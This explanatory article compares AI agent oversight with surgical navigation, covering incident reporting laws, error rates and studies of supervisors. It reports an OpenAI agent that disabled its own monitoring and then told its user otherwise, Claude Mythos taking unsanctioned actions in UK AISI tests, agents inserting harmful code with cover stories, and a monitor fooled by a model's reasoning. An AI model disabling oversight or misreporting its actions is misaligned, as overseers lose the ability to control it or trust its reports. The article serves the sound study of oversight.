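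These reports are voluntary, and each company decides which cases are serious enough to publish. Companies that search harder will find more incidents, so a long list may be a sign of good monitoring. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has given METR access to the records of its four hacking incidents for that purpose. As far as is publicly known, no outside group has examined the TruDi reports in a comparable way.

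### Counting runs, incidents and reports

AI developers' records can show how many times a system ran, a count missing from the TruDi reports. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a much higher rate in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five.

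The two rates are so far apart partly because the conditions differed. The Institute deliberately gave one powerful model internet access and tested it on hacking tasks with its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's total covered many runs of several models, and its search may have missed some incidents. If the Institute's runs were independent, nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 35%. Neither figure applies to an office coding agent that nobody has asked to attack anything.

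Counting news stories would be even more misleading. The AI Incident Database lists 16 reports for each of two Claude hacking incidents, so someone counting reports would get 32 instead of two. Several FDA reports may likewise describe one operation.

### Who must report, and how fast

US law requires medical device makers and hospitals to report serious problems. Individual surgeons may report to the FDA but don't have to. Since 2025, new laws have created some duties for AI developers as well.

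| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting rule | Manufacturers: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | FDA | 30 days after becoming aware, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| FDA device reporting rule | Hospitals: deaths and serious injuries | Manufacturer, and for deaths also the FDA | 10 working days after becoming aware |
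| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, which a voluntary code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The United States does not seem to have a general federal duty to report incidents involving AI agents.

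The AI laws cover only severe events. In the EU, a serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the published incidents happened during such testing. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, though it also covers some models that deceive their developer to escape control. The false tip probably met neither definition, and an agent deleting one person's files almost certainly wouldn't meet them either. A cross-hair that slips during surgery fits the reporting rules more easily, because the FDA's rule for manufacturers covers malfunctions that hurt nobody but could cause serious injury if they happened again.

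None of the rules in the table requires a company to report the total number of operations or agent tasks along with the incidents. The EU's medical device regulation comes closer by requiring makers of most higher-risk devices to report periodically on sales and estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. AI developers could meet a similar requirement fairly easily, since they already log their agents' runs.

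Shorter deadlines would help less than one might expect, because they run from when a company or hospital becomes aware of a problem. In the Philadelphia case, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, so even a one-day deadline would have saved only about a week.

### Errors that nobody notices

A supervisor can report an error only after noticing it. According to a court filing, Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records. If the lawyer is right, the surgeon had no reason to report an error until his patient fell ill. If the instrument had been just as far from its displayed position but next to harmless tissue, there would have been no stroke, no lawsuit and probably no report.

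User reports therefore miss many silent errors, and most of the errors they do include caused harm. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the share of silent errors missed could be large. Participants recognised fewer than half of the silent defects, so they could not have reported the rest.

The reasoning doesn't apply to every kind of report. People also blame a device for injuries it did not cause, and one dramatic case may produce a dozen reports. The total can therefore overcount visible harm while undercounting silent errors, so multiplying it by a fixed factor can't correct it.

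A search of an agent's records can find errors that the supervisor missed, as it did with the false tip. It works best when an error leaves a recognisable trace, such as a connection to an outside website. If an agent overwrites a colleague's changes because its copy of a file is out of date, the record may show only an ordinary edit. The search also must not rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the malicious Python package because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

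To measure an error rate, a team has to check work that nobody suspects is wrong. Stogowski and colleagues did this when they scanned every guide wire before inserting a screw. A company could do the same with agents by having someone compare the results of randomly chosen tasks with the live system. If a check of 200 tasks found six silent errors, the estimated rate would be about 3%, with a plausible range of 1% to 6%. The company would learn more about silent errors from those checks than from any number of complaints, provided that the checks could detect them.

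## Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences between the two fields make an agent's errors harder to catch than navigation errors, while others give supervisors options that surgeons don't have.

### Doing the work or reading about it

A surgeon who follows a wrong display still sees the tissue at the tip of the instrument and feels how firmly it resists, and neither sensation depends on the navigation system. Touch doesn't reliably reveal errors, but in the operation J. Patrick Johnson described, the surgeon was there to sense that something was wrong. Someone reading a report of the operation would have had much less evidence.

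A supervisor is often in that reader's position, which makes agents harder to supervise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents at work and relied mainly on reviewing the result. Many took shortcuts in that review, treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size, because the agent had written the code.

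Other developers were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of serious work. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which are easy to review afterwards. The interviews therefore show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are.

The supervisor's disadvantage is also partly a matter of choice, because supervisors can open the changed files but don't have to, whereas a surgeon can't avoid looking at the tissue. Surgeons may lose some of this advantage as robots take over drilling.

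### When the agent can affect the check

When a surgeon checks the navigation by touching a landmark, the check does not change how far a slipped reference frame has shifted the cross-hair. But an AI agent may do the work, write the tests and report the results, so one fault can spoil all three. This makes agents harder to supervise, and the surgical studies offer little guidance on the problem.

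In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring during a task and then told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, a direct look at the monitor or a log that the agent could not edit would have shown that the answer was false.

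One disclosure can't show how often agents misstate what they did, but there is better evidence on how often people notice sabotage. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted harmful code, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code. The most common reason was that people had barely reviewed the code (67%), followed by the agent's plausible cover story (22%).

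Outsiders can also influence an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Willison worries about this more than about accidental damage. An ordinary brain scan contains nothing that could instruct the navigation system to move the cross-hair.

Training may add a slower problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired supervisor approves work after a glance, and the developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next model. That model becomes better at producing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage supervisors to check even less. This can happen without any developer intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk but does not measure it.

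Training an agent on a check can weaken the check. Suppose the tests expose 50 of every 100 faulty programs that an agent writes. If training rewards the agent for passing those tests, it may learn to avoid exactly those 50 faults. It would then write half as many faulty programs, but the tests would catch none of the ones that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions. They also suggest giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted, to see whether it reports the failure.

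### Several agents at once

A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, usually with a team in the room, while a developer may supervise several agents alone. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, a coding agent generates roughly 25 to 35 words a second, and an adult reads about four. A supervisor doesn't need to read every word, but even one who read without pause would get through only 4 or 5% of what three agents wrote at once.

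Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three agent sessions at once. Developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was working on what. The team therefore built ParallelPilot, an interface that helps people divide the work, keeps a log of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on two comparable sets of six short coding tasks, one with the interface and one without.

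| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt their interventions redirected the agent, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The first three improvements are statistically clear, but the last two could easily be due to chance. Four of the 16 participants found the agents' output easier to verify with the interface, three found it harder and nine found no difference. Some also felt they understood the work less well, because they no longer had to piece together for themselves what each agent was doing.

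Participants finished tasks 63% faster with the interface. If the same share of tasks is faulty and people notice the same share of faults, 63% more faults will go unnoticed per hour. Long and colleagues did not plant errors, so their experiment can't show whether this happened. Still, it is easier to build a tool that shows when an agent has stopped than one that shows whether its work is right.

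### No formula for the expected error

Nobody can calculate the expected error of an agent's work the way engineers can for a registration. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for an Australian government department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that agents make up answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and respond differently to small changes in wording. Researchers still find these faults hard to characterise scientifically.

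This makes agents harder to supervise, but by less than it first seems, because the error calculation for a registration leaves out larger errors, such as those caused by the brain sinking or the frame being bumped. Surgeons have to check the patient to catch those errors, much as supervisors have to check the real system.

Reid and colleagues also point out that software suits agents unusually well, because programs can check much of the output and errors, except silent ones, tend to surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified person has to judge the result, and there may be no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with. Most of the evidence about agents in the earlier sections comes from software, so it may make supervision look easier than it will be in other fields.

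### Copies, logs and undoing

A surgeon can't put healthy brain tissue back, but a developer supervising an AI agent can usually restore an earlier version of a file, try a risky change on a copy of the database and look up afterwards which commands the agent ran. These options are probably the developer's greatest advantage over the surgeon, because they reduce the harm from errors that nobody catches in time.

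Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that companies had built on Claude, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and could not always tell whether a system was real or a test.

Even if only a small share of actions are irreversible, they can affect many tasks. If a task took 50 actions and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because such actions are likely to cluster in certain tasks. An agent that sends customer emails will take many irreversible actions, while one that edits code may take none.

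Undoing an action also helps only if someone has kept a copy and notices the error soon enough. Gupta's files were gone because the agent had overwritten them. If an agent introduces a mistake into a billing program, a developer may restore the old code in a minute, but by then thousands of customers may have paid the wrong amount.

### Planting errors to test the supervisor

People who supervise AI agents are easier to evaluate than surgeons, because software companies can plant a fault in real work and block it before it does any damage. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands in permission prompts. Researchers could ethically shift a surgeon's navigation display only in a simulation, where the surgeon knows that no patient is at risk.

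Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and propose that a supervisor who misses them take a break, move to other work or receive more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. People may also learn to look for the planted errors instead of real ones.

A supervisor who catches 3 of 20 planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so a company would learn more by combining results from many people than by ranking individuals. Planting errors more often would give better estimates but might also change how carefully supervisors check, since people in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed more careful just after a visible failure.

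### Agents that ask, and checks that don't tire

An agent can stop and ask for help when its instructions are unclear. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks become more complex, it also asks more often than people interrupt it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval before acting 11% of the time.

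This makes supervision easier, because the person doesn't have to spot every problem first. A navigation system can do this only crudely, by stopping when the camera loses sight of a marker. Neither kind of system can flag an error that doesn't show up in its own data, such as a slipped frame or Gemini CLI's failure to create the folder. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

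Software can also check every action an agent takes without becoming tired or bored. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches agents as they work without delaying each action, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo it. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic's auto mode reviews risky actions before they run, which is safer for actions that can't be reversed.

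### Better supervision or less of it?

Whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages depends partly on what people do as they get used to agents. Anthropic studied this in its records of Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between when Claude starts and when it stops.

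Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. People's reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so at least some of the reduction in intervention may have been justified.

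Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Repeated approvals tire people, delegating work gives them less practice at it, and seldom having to step in makes them lose track of what the system is doing. They are then poorly prepared when something unusual goes wrong. The argument extends what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators become less ready to take over as machines do more.

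Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, often while several other steps are in progress. They welcome better displays but argue that no display can remove the fatigue of a long session, and that employers must also provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, so it makes the decline plausible but does not show that it has happened to people who supervise agents.

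Anthropic's figures don't show which of the two readings is right, because they include interruptions but not the errors people missed. In an invented example, a beginner's agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and the beginner stops it five times. An experienced user takes on harder work, so the agent goes wrong in 30 of 100 turns, and the user stops it nine times. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches only 30% of the errors, compared with the beginner's 50%. Anthropic agrees that harder tasks may explain part of the rise in interruptions.

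People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up earlier. New users begin with manual approval switched on, so some of the change may come from people adjusting a setting to suit them. And Anthropic collected these data before it made auto mode the default, so a second model may now review the agent's actions when it runs without manual approval.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that experienced users stop paying attention altogether. It is unclear how much they lose by giving up permission prompts, since Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands. Both readings could be true of the same person, who might become quicker to notice that an agent has misunderstood a request but slower to find a subtle fault in its code. Planting the same errors in the work of new and experienced users would be a much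 better test than counting interruptions.

### Navigation helps on average

One objection is that navigation seems to improve surgeons' results, when it should worsen them if surgeons often miss its errors. Pedicle screws, which hold vertebrae together, are a good test. A surgeon drives them through the pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone beside the spinal canal.

Screws placed with navigation tend to end up closer to where they should be. *Accuracy of Lumbar Pedicle Screw Placement Based on Insertion Techniques* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Perdomo-Pantoja and colleagues, which found that 95.5% of screws placed with CT navigation stayed within the bone or broke through it by less than 4 mm. The figure was 93.1% for screws placed by hand and 91.5% for those placed with ordinary X-ray guidance.

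Navigation's effect on patient outcomes is less certain. *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement* (Singh, Sylvain and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 studies covering 91,285 patients. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours navigation, and the range in brackets shows the statistical uncertainty.

| Outcome | Navigation | By hand | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further surgery because of the screws or other hardware | 1.50% | 1.35% | 0.51 (0.35–0.77) |
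| Any unexpected return to the operating room | 2.32% | 2.10% | 0.63 (0.51–0.77) |

The percentages slightly favour working by hand, while the odds ratios clearly favour navigation. The percentages pool all the patients, and surgeons used navigation more often for deformities, injuries and long repairs, which are riskier. The odds ratios compare patients within each study before combining the results, which removes some of this imbalance. If 1.35% of patients would need hardware-related surgery without navigation, and navigation halves those odds, it prevents six or seven such operations per 1,000 patients.

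That "if" matters because 19 of the 21 studies looked back at existing records, and Singh and colleagues rate the overall risk of bias as high. According to the *Study protocol* of SPINAV, a randomised trial of navigation in spinal deformity surgery, differences between patients can also hide a benefit because surgeons often use navigation for the hardest cases.

Other studies found no benefit for patients. *Computer Assisted Navigation Does Not Improve Outcomes in Posterior Fusion*, a study of surgery for curvature of the spine in adolescents, cites a randomised trial by Laine and colleagues in which navigation made screws more accurate but did not reduce nerve complications. Only 41 patients in that trial had navigation, too few to show a difference in a rare complication. Many misplaced screws do no harm. In *Posterior Cervical Fixation*, which covers 332 neck operations, 12% of screws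 were out of position on the images, but only 6% of patients had a clinical failure related to their screws. *Power-drill fluoroscopy-controlled technique as an alternative to navigation-assisted pedicle screw placement* describes the added benefit of navigation as unclear for routine operations on normal anatomy.

Navigation probably reduces the number of badly placed screws and some of the repeat operations they cause. But we can infer very little from this about whether surgeons notice when the display is wrong. A made-up example with 10,000 screws shows why.

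Suppose surgeons working by hand misplace 7% of screws. With navigation, the display is right for 9,900 of 10,000 screws, and surgeons misplace 4% of those 9,900, or 396. The display is badly wrong for the other 100. A surgeon who notices the error places the screw by hand, with the usual 7% risk, while a surgeon who doesn't notice always misplaces it.

| Method | Misplaced because of a wrong display or the switch to working by hand | All misplaced screws |
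|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | 700 |
| Navigation, surgeons notice every wrong display | 7 | 403 |
| Navigation, surgeons notice one in five | 81 | 477 |
| Navigation, surgeons notice none | 100 | 496 |

Navigation is clearly more accurate than working by hand, even if surgeons never notice a wrong display. Overall accuracy is 96.0% if they always notice and 95.0% if they never do, and a study would need almost 8,000 screws in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. But of the 100 screws that patients receive when the display is wrong, 7 are misplaced if surgeons always notice and all 100 are misplaced if they never do.

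The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a company's agent saves half an hour on each of 1,000 tasks but, in one of them, destroys work that takes 200 hours to replace. The company is still 300 hours ahead, so using the agent makes sense. If a one-minute check before the riskiest step of each task would have prevented the loss, the checks would have taken about 17 hours and saved 200.
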